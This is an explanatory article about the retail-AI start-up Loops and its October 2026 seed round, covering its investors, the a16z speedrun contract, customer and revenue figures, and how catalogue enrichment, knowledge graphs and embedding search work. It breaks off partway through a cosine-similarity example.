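# Loops and its $3.5 million seed round for retail AI

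## What did Loops announce in October 2026?

Loops, also called Loops AI, is a start-up that sells artificial-intelligence software to online retailers. On 12 October 2026 it announced that it had raised $3.5 million in a seed round, an early sale of shares, or rights to future shares, to fund a young company. Five investors took part: a16z speedrun, the early-stage programme of the Californian venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz; the Japanese mobile operator NTT Docomo; Connecticut Innovations, the state of Connecticut's venture investment arm; and the venture firms Alumni Ventures and Monday Capital.

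Loops said it would spend the money on product development, "customer deployment capacity" and international expansion, according to Ingham's *Loops raises $3.5m to build an AI operating system for retailers* (2026), published on the day of the announcement. Deployment capacity presumably means people, because Loops sends staff to help retailers set up and tune the software. Haberler's *Uluslararası Yatırımcılardan 3,5 Milyon Dolar Yatırım Aldı* (2026), a Turkish news report from four days later, reported that the expansion would start with Japan, NTT Docomo's home market. This is a change from December 2025, when the company planned to grow in the Middle East, North Africa and Europe, according to Sultanli's *Turkish startup Loops AI secures investment from a16z Speedrun* (2025).

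Loops sells six functions as one system:

- search that takes a request in ordinary sentences
- product discovery, which means putting suitable products in front of shoppers who may not know what to ask for
- shopping assistance, a chat program that answers questions and suggests products
- customer operations, the service conversations that go on before and after a sale
- product enrichment, which uses AI to fill in or rewrite the shop's product descriptions
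- virtual try-on, which makes a picture of the shopper wearing or using a product

Loops argues retailers now buy these things separately and then have to make them work together. Its president, İlker Selim Zorluoğlu, said in the announcement that the biggest mistake the company sees is "treating AI as a collection of features".

Nearly all press coverage of the round comes from the company's own announcement. Agile Brand Guide published *Loops raises $3.5M to build the AI operating system for commerce* (2026) the same day, under the announcement's headline. Salivio (2026), in *Loops raises USD $3.5 million for commerce AI push*, gives the same figures as Ingham and quotes the same two people in the same words. In Turkey, Webrazzi's *Loops AI, a16z Speedrun ve NTT'nin katıldığı turda 3,5 milyon dolar yatırım* (2026) names the same five investors. Their agreement is good evidence of what Loops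 announced, but it doesn't independently confirm any of the company's claims.

### How an online shop works, and what Loops wants to replace

An online shop stores data about its products in a catalogue. A dress, for example, has a record with fields for its name, description, price, sizes, colour and stock. The shop's software uses these records to build the pages shoppers see.

Shoppers usually reach the right page through keyword search or filters. Keyword search compares the shopper's words with those in the product records, and filters narrow the list by attributes such as colour, size and price. Both depend on what somebody typed into the catalogue. If the supplier left the colour field blank, a green dress disappears from the list when the shopper ticks "green".

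Keyword search also struggles when shoppers describe a situation instead of a product. Patnaik, writing for the business-software company Salesforce, gives the example of "comfortable shoes for standing all day at a wedding". Patnaik says a traditional search returns every product with the word "shoes" in it, while a search by meaning considers "comfortable", "standing all day" and "wedding" together. Salesforce has software of its own to sell, and the contrast is less stark in many real shops, whose keyword engines can rank results and recognise synonyms. But keyword search may still miss a low-heeled sandal that would suit this shopper, because the sandal's record may contain none of those words apart from "shoes", and possibly not even that.

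When search and filters fail, the shopper can write to the shop. The message joins a support queue, where staff or a chatbot answers it, often using different software from the search box. Whoever answers may not know what the shopper has already searched for, and what the question reveals doesn't reach the catalogue unless someone adds it. Loops says its system avoids these problems because every function uses the same information about the products, the business and the shopper.

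Retailers judge such software largely by the conversion rate, the share of shop visits that end in a purchase. The main sales result in the October announcement is a comparison of conversion rates for the Turkish supermarket chain A101.

The announcement also uses "conversion" in a second sense, to mean a retailer becoming a paying customer after a pilot, which is a limited trial before it decides whether to buy. Loops reports that 64% of its pilots have converted in this sense; the figure doesn't measure how many shoppers bought something. The "more than 70 customers and pilots" that the company claims include both paying retailers and retailers still trying the product.

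Investors in a seed round take a stake in the company, or a right to one later. Unlike a bank, they do not expect scheduled repayments. They make money only if the company becomes more valuable and they can eventually sell their stake. Companies that do well usually go on to raise larger rounds, called Series A, Series B and so on.

### The founders and the gift from Bali

Loops traces its origin to a gift that Zorluoğlu tried to buy for his two-year-old daughter. According to Ingham, he was in Bali with his co-founder, Ari Nazir, when he messaged the retailer, waited hours for a reply and did not buy the gift. Nazir then built the first prototype in a weekend.

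The founders conclude from this that shoppers had already got used to telling AI what they wanted in plain language, while most of online retail still relied on keyword search, filters and separate support queues. The anecdote, which names no retailer and gives no date, supports a narrower point about customer support, because Zorluoğlu found a shop but nobody there answered him in time. The company's early public descriptions also emphasize customer service. The case for better search and product data may be just as good, but it needs other evidence.

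Sources differ on how many founders there were. Salivio names two, Nazir and Zorluoğlu. Sultanli, writing ten months earlier, adds a third, Yusuf Bahadır. The investor's own profile of the company, a16z speedrun's *Loops AI*, lists a team of four:

| Person | Role at Loops |
|---|---|
| Ari Nazir | Chief executive |
| İlker Selim Zorluoğlu | President |
| Yusuf Bahadır | Chief technology officer |
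| Hakan Baş | Co-founder |

Each of the four is called a co-founder in at least one source, so the sources probably differ in whom they mention, not in who they think works there. Start-ups also sometimes give the title to people who join later, which might explain why the December 2025 account omits Baş.

Baş has the best-known record of the four. a16z speedrun's *Hakan Bas* says he co-founded Peak Games, a Turkish maker of mobile games that the American company Zynga bought for $1.8 billion. Nazir's profile, a16z speedrun's *Ari Nazir*, describes his past briefly ("Entrepreneur since high school") and says more about competitors, whom he calls fragmented and whose products he describes as simple chatbots.

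### Where the company is, and which company it is

Loops started in Istanbul, according to Sultanli, and Haberler still calls it a Turkish start-up. Ingham, Salivio and a16z speedrun place its headquarters in San Francisco. In December 2025, Loops AI announced an earlier investment from a16z speedrun in a press release with an Istanbul dateline. The release describes a company with headquarters in the United States and operations in Türkiye, the Middle East and North Africa.

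Merchants use Shopify to build online shops, to which they can add other companies' apps. Shopify's listing for the company's app, *Loops AI*, names the developer as Loop Smart AI Inc. and gives a third address, in West Bloomfield, Michigan, a suburb of Detroit. This is weak evidence of an office there, because it may be only a postal or registration address. The product remains close to its first market, since the app comes in Turkish and English and works with the Turkish e-commerce companies Trendyol, Akinon and Ideasoft.

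Tech.eu's *Loop Smart*, an entry in a database of European funding rounds, lists an Istanbul start-up of that name that raised a small round in July 2025. It is almost certainly the same company as Loops. The name fits Loops's legal name, the city fits, and Monday Capital invested in both rounds. a16z speedrun says Loops was founded in 2025, which is also consistent.

Loops is easy to confuse with four other companies that have similar names. Loops.ai, a product-analytics company, raised a $14 million seed round led by Scale Venture Partners (Tseitlin, 2026). Loop AI, which makes back-office software for restaurants and retailers, raised $14 million from a group that included Alumni Ventures (Loop AI, 2026). The other two are both called Loop. One sells AI for logistics and supply chains and raised $95 million in April (Loop, 2026). The other handles returns and exchanges for online brands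 and is based in Columbus, according to Shopify's *Loop*.

### From "autonomous agents" to an "operating system"

Over about fifteen months Loops has described itself in several ways. The July 2025 entry describes Loop Smart as a start-up using AI to redefine "customer experience", a trade term that covers service and support. By December it described itself as "building autonomous agents for e-commerce". An agent here is a program that takes steps towards a goal by itself, whereas an ordinary chatbot only replies. The December release described agents that handled sales, service and marketing, from recommending a product to following up after the purchase, on shops' own websites and on channels such as WhatsApp. They were meant to replace the older kind of chatbot.

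The Shopify app launched on 1 January 2026 with a more modest pitch. It was called "Live Chatbot", and its description promised automated support and a single helpdesk. Shoplist's *Loops AI* (2026), a page on a site that tracks changes to Shopify apps, shows that by 19 February the app had been renamed "Search & Chat Agent" and a line about resolving support tickets had been replaced by one about going "beyond keywords". An undated profile of Zorluoğlu, a16z speedrun's *Ilker Zorluoglu*, seems to date from around this period or slightly earlier. It has the tagline "Agentic AI for commerce" and lists 12 employees. The investor's main profile of Loops now lists 21 and uses the phrase "AI native operating systems for commerce".

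In October 2026 the headline used the phrase "AI operating system for commerce" for Loops's own product. Bahadır had used a similar term ten months earlier, near the end of the December release, which was about agents. He called agentic commerce, meaning shopping in which AI agents do the selling and the service, "a new operating system for brands", but he was describing a whole way of doing business.

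Loops also shifted its criticism from chatbots that could not do enough, its target in December, to retailers with "five different AI products", each of which understands a part of the customer. Its list of functions had grown to include product enrichment and virtual try-on. The December release mentions neither, though in it Loops promised to add "visual shopping" later. A start-up looking for money and customers has good reason to pick the grandest label it can defend, but the change seems to go beyond the label.

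The term "operating system" describes Loops's ambition better than the product it sells. Other programs on a computer can't run without the operating system, whereas Loops sits on top of software the retailer already has. Its Shopify listing says merchants can keep their existing theme and "tech stack", and a16z speedrun says much the same about larger deployments. If a retailer removed Loops, the shop would still have its catalogue, checkout and orders. The ambition is for search, assistance and service to all run through one shared layer owned by Loops. Zorluoğlu thinks the same architecture could eventually serve industries beyond retail, and Salivio names financial services and energy as the ones the company has in mind.

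The product a small merchant can buy today is much narrower. The Shopify app offers search, chat, product recommendations within the chat, and reports on how they perform. Its advertised features do not include virtual try-on or product enrichment.

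## Who invested, and what can $3.5 million pay for?

The October 2026 round is the fourth investment in Loops to become public in fifteen months. Only two of the four amounts are public, and none of the coverage gives a valuation.

| Date | Investors | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Monday Capital, Mantra, US angel investors | About $400,000 |
| September 2025 | Launch Accelerator | Undisclosed |
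| December 2025 | a16z speedrun | Undisclosed |
| October 2026 | a16z speedrun, NTT Docomo, Connecticut Innovations, Alumni Ventures, Monday Capital | $3.5 million |

### The three earlier investments

The first investment dates from 9 July 2025. Tech.eu puts it at €345,340, about $400,000 at the time, and Pipeseed's *Monday Capital*, an entry in another funding database, lists it as $400,000. The money came from Monday Capital, Mantra and some American angel investors, who are individuals investing their own money in young companies. Tech.eu calls this a seed round and Pipeseed calls it pre-seed. Neither term has a fixed definition, so the October round was the company's second seed round by Tech.eu's label and its first by Pipeseed's.

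Mantra is almost certainly MANTRA, a company that runs a blockchain, which is a record of transactions that many computers share. MANTRA's *Check In* lists the start-ups in its accelerator, a programme that gives young companies money and advice. One of them, "Loop RWA", has Loop Smart's web address. RWA stands for real-world assets, the crypto industry's term for things like loans or property that people trade as digital tokens.

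MANTRA's *RWAccelerator 1:1 with Loop RWA* describes a very different business from the one announced in October. Companies in Türkiye, Egypt and nearby countries often can't afford to borrow because interest rates are so high. Loop planned to supply them with AI agents for customer service and record all the agents' activity on the blockchain. Crypto lenders could check those records and then lend against a company's subscription income. MANTRA says ten enterprise customers had already adopted the agents. Loop's customer-service work grew into the product it sells now, but the company's December 2025 release and coverage of the October round don't mention the lending plan.

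Launch Accelerator, a Silicon Valley programme, accepted Loops in September 2025 and invested an undisclosed amount. Its founder, Jason Calacanis, is known for early investments in Uber and Robinhood. *Türkiye’den Silikon Vadisi’ne* (2025), a Turkish news report on the deal, repeats the $400,000 figure for the first round. It lists tourism, logistics and finance, alongside online retail, as industries that Loops served.

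The a16z speedrun investment followed in December 2025. Loops AI left the sum out of its press release, and Sultanli reported it as undisclosed. But the programme offers its companies a standard contract, which allows a good guess at the amount.

### The a16z speedrun contract

Loops belongs to the programme's sixth intake, according to its programme profile. This seems to be the winter and spring 2026 intake, for which a16z advertised an investment of up to $1 million in two halves.

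The programme pays the first $500,000 straight away and gets 10% of the company through a SAFE, a "simple agreement for future equity". Under a SAFE, the investor pays now and receives shares later, usually when the company next sells shares at an agreed price. Start-ups like SAFEs because they are short, carry no interest and postpone most of the negotiation over what the company is worth.

Paying $500,000 for 10% amounts to valuing the company at $5 million. The 10% then shrinks when new investors arrive. If they buy 20% of the company, everyone who was there before keeps 80% of what they had, and the programme's 10% becomes 8%. (This assumes the common form of SAFE, which fixes the percentage just before the new money comes in.)

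The second $500,000 goes into the start-up's next round if that round happens within 18 months. It buys shares on the same terms as the other investors get, according to TechCrunch's *How to get into a16z's super-competitive Speedrun startup accelerator program*, which calls the deal "a bit pricey". Y Combinator, another accelerator, typically takes 7% for $125,000 and adds $375,000 on terms that depend on later investors.

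a16z speedrun's *The Deal* lists some further conditions. The programme asks for a "pro rata" right, which lets an investor buy enough shares in later rounds to keep its percentage, and wants the founders to set shares aside for future employees. It does not take a board seat. Companies also receive credits worth more than $5 million for cloud computing, AI models and other software. These could matter a good deal to Loops, which presumably has to pay for computing every time its software answers a shopper.

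a16z speedrun's *FAQ* says the programme generally offers the standard deal instead of negotiating. Loops therefore probably got these terms, though neither side has said so.

### Does the $3.5 million include a16z speedrun's earlier money?

The public information doesn't settle this, partly because two separate payments are involved.

The October round came about ten months after the December investment, well inside the 18-month window for the second payment, and it exceeds the $2 million minimum that a16z speedrun now sets. If Loops has the standard deal, up to $500,000 of the round is probably that second payment, which would leave about $3 million from the other four investors. a16z speedrun's participation would also be less informative, because the programme may have been fulfilling a 2025 commitment rather than making a new decision based on the company's results.

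The $3.5 million may or may not include the first payment. Start-ups often count earlier SAFEs when they announce a round, since the SAFEs typically turn into shares at that point. If Loops did this, at most $3 million was new in October, and the company may already have spent some of the rest. It would then have raised about $3.9 million since July 2025. If the first payment is separate, the total is about $4.4 million. Neither total includes the Launch money.

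None of the coverage names a lead investor, who usually sets the price and puts in the most money. a16z speedrun is listed first, but it says in its FAQ that it generally doesn't lead seed rounds.

### The five investors and their reasons

By April 2026 a16z speedrun had invested more than $300 million in over 250 companies, according to *Applications for a16z speedrun SR007 are now open* (Behrouzan and Lu, 2026). That averages roughly $1.2 million each, which is small for its parent firm, whose usual cheque is $10 million or $20 million according to *Why a16z is investing up to $1M in very early stage startups* (Chen, 2025). Chen, who works on the programme, argues that many very young companies wouldn't know what to do with that much money but would still benefit from the firm's staff of nearly 600, who help with areas such as hiring, partnerships and finance.

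TechCrunch reports that more than 19,000 start-ups applied for one recent intake of the programme, probably the one Loops joined, and that fewer than 0.4% got in, which works out at about 76 at most. The programme chooses companies very early, mostly for their founders, and doesn't require them to have customers. Acceptance is therefore a good sign about the team but much weaker evidence about the product.

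Fareed Mosavat, an investment partner at a16z speedrun, explained in the October announcement why speedrun invested. According to Salivio, he said the link between better AI and business value is "unusually clear" in commerce. He also cited the company's pilot conversion and "early customer expansion", which presumably means that existing customers are buying more. Loops has published one number for pilot conversion and none for expansion.

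NTT Docomo invests in start-ups through a subsidiary, NTT DOCOMO Ventures. NTT DOCOMO's *Establishment of DOCOMO Innovation Fund IV, a Corporate Venture Investment Fund* (2025) announced a new fund of 15 billion yen ($100 million at 150 yen to the dollar), starting on 1 January 2026, with the stated purpose of strengthening cooperation with promising start-ups. Corporate funds like this look for useful partners for the parent company as well as for profit. That fits a statement, cited by Küstür (2026) in *Loops AI 3,5 milyon dolar yatırım aldı*, in which NTT DOCOMO Ventures said it would explore possible areas of collaboration with Loops. The statement doesn't commit Docomo to using or selling Loops's software.

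NTT DOCOMO Ventures has backed other companies that make AI agents. In August 2026, NTT DOCOMO Ventures (2026) announced an investment in Knowledge Work, a Tokyo company whose agents help sales staff. Its investment in Stract, a Japanese company that makes a shopping agent called Dondo, is more relevant to Loops. According to Telecompaper's *NTT invests in Japanese e-commerce AI agent developer Stract*, Dondo helps people find, compare and buy products. It shows prices, coupons and cashback offers, and recommends products based on users' shopping and browsing records if they agree to share them.

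Dondo's agent for shoppers could complement Loops' product for retailers, because such an agent needs product data that software can read, and Loops says its product enrichment makes catalogues readable by AI systems as well as by people. The two could also conflict, because a shopper's agent is useful partly for finding the same item cheaper at another shop, which could lose the first shop the sale. None of the coverage mentions a plan to connect the two products.

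The coverage doesn't include the other three investors' reasons for investing. Alumni Ventures pools money from individuals, many of them university alumni, and invests it in a large number of start-ups. Connecticut Innovations' involvement is harder to explain, because a state venture fund normally exists to develop its state's economy, and none of Loops' known addresses is in Connecticut. Loops may intend to open an office or hire people there.

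Monday Capital is the only named investor from July 2025 to invest again. It has followed Loops as an investor for more than a year, so its return is some evidence that things have gone reasonably well, though the evidence would be stronger if the size of its second investment were public. Mantra and Launch aren't on the October list, but this means little because many very early investors skip later rounds.

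### What share of Loops did the money buy?

This depends on the valuation, which Loops hasn't published. Companies often keep their valuations private. Fortune (2026) reported that Interloom, a Munich company that makes AI agents for business processes, did so when it raised $16.5 million in March.

The share sold in the round is the money raised divided by the company's value afterward, which includes the new cash. The valuations below are assumptions.

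| Assumed value after the round | Share that $3.5 million buys | What an earlier 10% stake becomes | Value as a multiple of $500,000 in yearly subscriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| $15 million | 23% | 7.7% | 30 |
| $20 million | 17.5% | 8.3% | 40 |
| $35 million | 10% | 9% | 70 |

Seed investors often take around a fifth of a company, which would suggest something like the first two rows. The famous investor might have raised the price, and the small revenue might have lowered it.

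These shares are correct only if all $3.5 million was new money. If the total includes a16z speedrun's first $500,000, the new money was $3 million, which bought 20%, 15% or about 9% of the company at the same three valuations.

a16z speedrun's own stake is easier to estimate. If it had the standard 10% and put another $500,000 into a round made up entirely of new money, the second payment would buy 3.3%, 2.5% or 1.4%, depending on the valuation. That would roughly make up for the dilution of the first stake, leaving the programme with between 10% and 11% of Loops at any of the three valuations. The founders have no such protection, so their combined share falls with every round.

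### Customers, pilots and revenue

The company's business figures come from different dates and don't all count the same thing.

| Date | Figures |
|---|---|
| Undated, probably mid-2025 | Ten enterprise customers |
| December 2025 | Over 50 brands |
| Undated, 2026 | $500,000 in annual recurring revenue, 12 employees |
| Undated, later in 2026 | $500,000 or more in annual recurring revenue, 21 employees, more than 70 customers and pilots |
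| October 2026 | More than 70 customers and pilots, 64% of pilots converted |

Loops probably did grow from ten customers to 50, but it is less clear that it then grew to 70. The December figure of 50 is for brands that Loops was "serving", while the October figure of 70 includes pilots. If the December count included no pilots, the number of paying customers could have risen, stayed flat or fallen since then.

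The named customers have changed too. In December Loops AI named the Turkish clothing brands Tudors and Paulmark, the phone reseller EasyCep, the hotel brands Radisson Collection and Mövenpick, and Procter & Gamble's Fairy. The October coverage lists bigger Turkish retailers: the supermarket chain A101, the fashion company Mavi and, in the Turkish press, the department-store chain Boyner. Winning these retailers would be real progress for a company founded in 2025. Loops hasn't said how many of the December brands are still customers.

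#### Why the 64% needs a count

Loops hasn't said how many pilots its 64% conversion figure covers. It could be as few as 11, since 7 of 11 rounds to 64%, and a percentage based on so few pilots could easily have come out quite differently.

The usual way to express this is a 95% confidence interval, a range of long-run rates that are reasonably compatible with the result. Here it is for three possible counts:

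| Pilots converted | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 7 of 11 | 35% to 85% |
| 16 of 25 | 45% to 80% |
| 32 of 50 | 50% to 76% |

With 25 pilots, the long-run rate might be anywhere from a little under half to four in five. These are Wilson intervals, which are more reliable than the simplest textbook formula for small samples. They assume the pilots are a fair sample of future ones, which is doubtful here because a start-up's first pilots often come through the founders' contacts, and Japanese retailers who have never heard of Loops may be harder to convert than Turkish ones.

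The conversion rate also depends on which pilots Loops counts. Counting only finished pilots would be reasonable, but if Loops also leaves out retailers who went quiet halfway through, the rate is too high. A pilot that converts to a $25 monthly plan also counts the same as one that converts to a national contract.

#### Revenue

Annual recurring revenue is the yearly value of the subscriptions a company has at a given moment. It can be much higher than the money received over the past twelve months, particularly if many customers signed up recently.

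The current profiles of the company and its chief executive on the a16z speedrun site give revenue as "$500k+". This figure seems to be older than the rest of the page. a16z speedrun's *Yusuf Bahadir*, a profile of the chief technology officer from earlier in 2026, already gave $500,000 when Loops had 12 employees. Loops has since grown to 21 employees, and its revenue has presumably grown too, but no newer figure is public. The coverage of the October announcement doesn't mention revenue, which would be more informative to an outsider than the number of customers and pilots.

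Even the old figure is informative when set beside the company's prices. Shopify lists three plans for the app:

| Plan | Price per month | AI replies per month | Price per reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starter | $25 | 500 | 5 cents |
| Basic | $120 | 1,000 | 12 cents |
| Pro | $200 | 5,000 | 4 cents |

The price per reply applies only if the merchant uses the whole allowance. A shop on the Pro plan that needs only 1,000 replies pays 20 cents for each. Paying annually takes about 18% off.

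Basic, the middle plan, is oddly expensive. Moving from Starter to Basic costs an extra $95 a month and adds 500 replies, or 19 cents per added reply. Moving from Basic to Pro adds 4,000 replies at 2 cents each. Basic also includes three user accounts, a more advanced monthly report and the removal of the "Powered by Loops AI" label, but a merchant who has outgrown Starter still has good reason to go straight to Pro.

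If all 70 of the company's customers and pilots paid for the Pro plan, they would bring in $168,000 a year, about a third of the $500,000. So most of the revenue must come from larger contracts that Loops negotiates directly, whose prices aren't public. The Shopify app had no reviews, which also suggests that small merchants are a minor part of the business so far. If a few big Turkish retailers provide most of the income, losing one would noticeably reduce it, but Loops hasn't published a breakdown.

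### How long the money could last

Staff are usually the biggest cost of a young software company. If each of the 21 employees costs an assumed $100,000 a year, including taxes and benefits, $3.5 million would cover 20 months of the $2.1 million annual payroll, until about June 2028. An engineer in San Francisco would cost much more than $100,000 and one in Istanbul probably less, and Loops doesn't say how many of its staff work in each city.

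Changing one assumption at a time gives a sense of the range:

| Assumption | Months |
|---|---|
| 21 staff at $100,000 each, no revenue | 20 |
| The same staff, with $500,000 a year coming in from customers | 26 |
| The same staff and no revenue, but only $3 million in cash | 17 |
| 26 staff, for example with a team of five in Japan, no revenue | 16 |
| 21 staff at $60,000 each, no revenue | 33 |

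All of these leave out computing, offices, travel and marketing. The a16z speedrun credits might cover much of the computing for a while, though each partner sets its own terms and can change them. Growing revenue would make the money last longer.

$3.5 million pays for about 35 years of one person's work at $100,000 a year. That has to cover product development, deployment and expansion abroad. Deployment could be the most demanding, because each new large retailer may need some staff time before it brings in much money. If deployment doesn't get quicker with practice, Loops will need to hire roughly as fast as its sales grow.

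Start-ups also try to raise more money before they run out. If Loops allows six months to find its next investors, it would want stronger results to show them by around the end of 2027.

The round is small beside many other AI investments of the time. Thri5 raised $5.4 million and Marklo $5 million in comparable rounds. Loops.ai, an unrelated product-analytics company, raised four times as much as Loops in its seed round, as Tseitlin announced in February. The Turkish technology site that carried Küstür's article listed five other funding rounds from the same week, ranging from $7 million for GUDEA, which monitors social media for emerging crises, to $44 million for Zenzap, a messaging app for work. News sites favour big rounds, and some of those companies are probably at a later stage, so the list exaggerates how small Loops's round is. Interloom may be a fairer comparison. It raised $3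 million in its seed round in March 2024 and $16.5 million two years later, according to Fortune.

In a small round, the founders give up less of the company at a given valuation, but Loops has less money to recover from mistakes than a competitor with $14 million.

### Japan first, then Europe and Southeast Asia

Gün (2026), in *İlker Selim Zorluoğlu*, reports that Loops wants to enter Japan first and then grow in Europe and Southeast Asia. Docomo's investment is the obvious explanation for the turn away from the Middle East and North Africa, although Loops may have been looking at Japan before Docomo became involved.

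Beyond money, an investor like Docomo can help a foreign start-up mainly by introducing it to large companies that would ignore an unknown supplier. But its promise to explore collaboration is a weak reason to choose Japan as a first market, and Loops would be leaving the region where its known customers are. The product also needs a lot of work before a Japanese shop could use it. The Shopify app comes only in Turkish and English. Search by meaning has to handle Japanese, which is normally written without spaces between words, and service conversations have to be polite by local standards. Modern language models already handle Japanese well, so most of the work is likely to be testing, connecting to Japanese shop software, and hiring people to sell and support the product locally.

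Zorluoğlu told Gün that Loops is already working on applications for financial services and energy. Finance isn't entirely new to the company, as the September 2025 report listed it among the industries Loops served. Loops could be useful in both sectors because banks and electricity suppliers also have products that customers struggle to understand and many people waiting for answers. But much of what Loops has built deals with shop catalogues, and a wrong answer about a loan can do far more harm than one about a dress, which is partly why regulators watch financial firms so closely.

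Loops seems unlikely to be able to expand into three new regions and two new industries with 21 people and $3.5 million. Japan alone looks feasible if the company keeps its team there small, but the other expansions would probably have to wait for a bigger round.

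## How does the system work?

Loops doesn't seem to have published a technical paper, and the clearest public account of its design comes from an investor, NTT DOCOMO Ventures. According to Küstür, the investor said that Loops turns a brand's catalogue into a knowledge graph, which records products and the relations between them. Natural-language search and customer chat both use this graph. Loops offers its functions as modules, so a retailer can use one or several.

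Otherwise the public descriptions cover what each function does and very little about how.

| Function | What Loops or an investor has said | What is still unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Product enrichment | Fills gaps in the catalogue and rewrites descriptions and attributes | Whether it reads photos, and who checks the results |
| Knowledge graph | Holds catalogue data for search and chat | Where the relations come from, and how often they change |
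| Search | Finds products by intent, without relying on keywords or filters | How it ranks products and handles limits like price |
| Shopping assistant | Answers questions about products, sizes and shipping on several channels | When it passes a conversation to staff |
| Virtual try-on | Shows shoppers a product on themselves | How it makes the picture, and whether it takes size into account |

Other companies and researchers have published much more about systems like this, and Loops probably works in broadly the same way.

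Suppose a shopper types "a warm waterproof jacket for a rainy commute" into a clothing shop's search box, and asks for size M and a price under $150. The shop stocks a suitable parka for $139. Its title is "Insulated commuter parka", and its description mentions a "10K membrane" and taped seams, which have strips of tape to stop water coming through the stitching. The fields for colour and waterproofing are blank, and only the photo shows that the parka has a hood. (The shop and its products are imaginary.)

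### Product enrichment

The shopper can only find the parka easily if the catalogue describes it properly, so the work starts before anyone searches. *Scaling E-Commerce Attribute Extraction with Parallel Decoding* (Vedula, Dhyani and colleagues, 2026) describes how Amazon does this. A large language model first looks at sample products in each category and picks up to 20 attributes that matter most to buyers. For coffee makers, these include pump pressure and tank capacity. The software then merges attributes that mean the same thing, such as "Water Resistance", "Waterproof rating" and "IP Water Rating". Otherwise, a filter on one of the three would miss products that use the other two.

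A smaller model, which Amazon trained on 100,000 examples from the large one, then reads each product's text and fills in the values. If the text doesn't contain a value, the model should leave the field blank. For the parka, it might take the taped seams and the 10K membrane as evidence that the jacket is waterproof. ("10K" is shorthand for a fabric that withstands a 10-metre column of water in a laboratory test.)

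Amazon used another language model to grade the results for 20,000 products, and people graded the results for 500 in a further check. Both rated about 85% of the answers correct. The grading model came from the same family as the one that produced the training examples, which could have made its grading lenient, but the similar result from human graders makes this less of a worry.

The 85% includes correct blanks, which made up about a third of all answers. The grading model marked 4.6% of answers as having no clear support in the text, 3.5% as blank where the text contained a value, and about 2% as wrong. Most of the other errors were in the wrong format or too ambiguous to grade. On closer inspection, about half of the unsupported values were reasonable inferences, such as "plastic" from "BPA-free".

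Shoppers mostly see fields that the model has filled in. By Amazon's figures, roughly 7% of those values are wrong or invented, counting reasonable inferences as correct and leaving out format errors and ambiguous cases.

Amazon's system reads only text, so it would miss the parka's hood. Amazon also tested it only on English catalogues, whereas most of Loops's known customers are Turkish.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting to Predict*, worked on the problem of photos for AliExpress, Alibaba's international shopping site. During training, they gave their model a guess at the answer, often copied from a similar product, and taught it to keep or correct the guess using the product's photo and text. On 34,042 test examples from AliExpress, the model scored 91.4 out of 100 on F1, which combines the share of its answers that are right with the share of the right answers it finds.

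The model scored much higher on easy attributes (95.4) than on hard ones (76.8), a difference the average hides. Zhang and colleagues defined hard attributes as those where an ordinary version of the model scored below 85. These attributes often have several values that look alike, and "waterproof" and "water-resistant" could easily be such a pair.

In 72% of its errors on the AliExpress data, the model gave the most common value for that attribute and type of product, compared with 22% on a public set of test products. If most jackets in a shop are only water-resistant, such a model will tend to label the rare waterproof one as water-resistant. Its errors will fall mainly on unusual products, which are the ones shoppers most need a good search to find.

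Published error rates also depend on how answers are scored. In *Beyond Exact Match*, Dwivedi and Soni (2026) had two cheap language models find the brand, colour, size and material of 200 products, using four different sets of instructions. They scored the resulting 6,400 answers in two ways. The models' average F1 was about 0.50 when an answer had to match the official one exactly, and about 0.62 when a close match was enough.

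Exact matching can be unfair, because it rejects "Fiji Natural Artesian Water" if the official answer is "Fiji". But the looser method gives full marks when one answer contains the other, so "waterproof" would pass even if the right answer were "not waterproof". A retailer comparing suppliers should therefore ask them all to process the same few hundred products from its own catalogue, and have its own staff mark the results.

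The computing is cheap. Amazon's small model processed 30 million products for about $5,000, and the large model would have cost about $63,000. At the large model's rate, a shop with 50,000 products would pay about $105.

Checking the results costs far more. With 20 fields per product, that shop would get nearly 600,000 filled-in values, and at Amazon's error rates about 40,000 of them would be wrong. Checking every value at ten seconds each would take one person over 1,600 hours, or most of a working year. It makes more sense to check only the fields where mistakes do real harm. An invented "nut-free" claim in a supermarket like A101 could put someone in hospital, while a wrong colour is only a nuisance.

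Loops also rewrites product descriptions, which can introduce more errors. In making the copy more attractive, a model may change "water-resistant" to "waterproof" or leave out technical details such as taped seams. Keeping the supplier's original text next to the new version would make these changes easy to spot.

### The knowledge graph

A knowledge graph adds links between things to the catalogue's separate records. The parka's part of one might contain:

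- parka → is a → jacket
- parka → has → taped seams
- taped seams → help with → rain
- parka → fits over → fleece liner
- parka → suits → commuting

Software can follow these links to answer questions that no single record covers. A shopper who wants something for rain can find the parka through the link to its seams, even if the parka's description doesn't include the word "rain". If the shopper then asks what to wear underneath, the fleece liner is one link away.

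Loops hasn't explained where its links come from. Some could come from the catalogue. Others could come from past orders, since people who buy the parka may also buy the liner, or from a language model's general knowledge about clothes. Each source has problems. For example, new products have few past orders, and a language model may be wrong about a particular product. Companies also sometimes use the term "knowledge graph" for little more than a well-organized product table.

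Building such a graph automatically is still difficult. Hongwimol and colleagues' *AutoPKG* (2026) describes a group of AI agents that build one from shop listings and keep it up to date. The agents work out product types and attributes without a fixed list. Only one agent can change the graph, which should help prevent conflicting entries. The system scored 0.531 on F1 when it extracted attribute values from text and images.

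This is far below Alibaba's 91.4 out of 100, but the tasks are different. Alibaba's model fills in one known attribute at a time, usually from a fixed list of valid answers, while AutoPKG has to create much of the list as it goes. A shop with a settled list of attributes should get better results than AutoPKG did.

Because search and the assistant use the same graph, a mistake in it affects both. If enrichment wrongly marks a thin windbreaker as waterproof, search will recommend it for rain and the assistant will tell shoppers that it keeps them dry. A shopper who gets both answers may take the second as confirmation of the first. Separate tools might give conflicting answers, which would at least warn the shopper. However, a mistake in the shared graph only has to be corrected once.

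### Search: comparing the request with the products

Most systems that search by meaning use embeddings, which are lists of numbers, or vectors, that a model produces from text. The model is trained to give similar vectors to texts with similar meanings. The shop calculates a vector for every product in advance and one for each request when it comes in.

The usual way to compare two vectors is cosine similarity:

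cos(q, p) = (q₁p₁ + q₂p₂ + … + qₙpₙ) / (|q| × |p|)

Here q is the request's vector and p is the product's. The length of q, written |q|, is the square root of q₁² + q₂² + … + qₙ², and |p| is calculated the same way. A result of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction, and 0 means they are perpendicular.

Real vectors have hundreds or thousands of numbers, and people can rarely name what each one means. The simplified example below uses three numbers with clear meanings to compare the parka with a dog coat whose title contains most of the shopper's words.

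| | Warmth | Rain protection | For pets | Cosine with the request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The request | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
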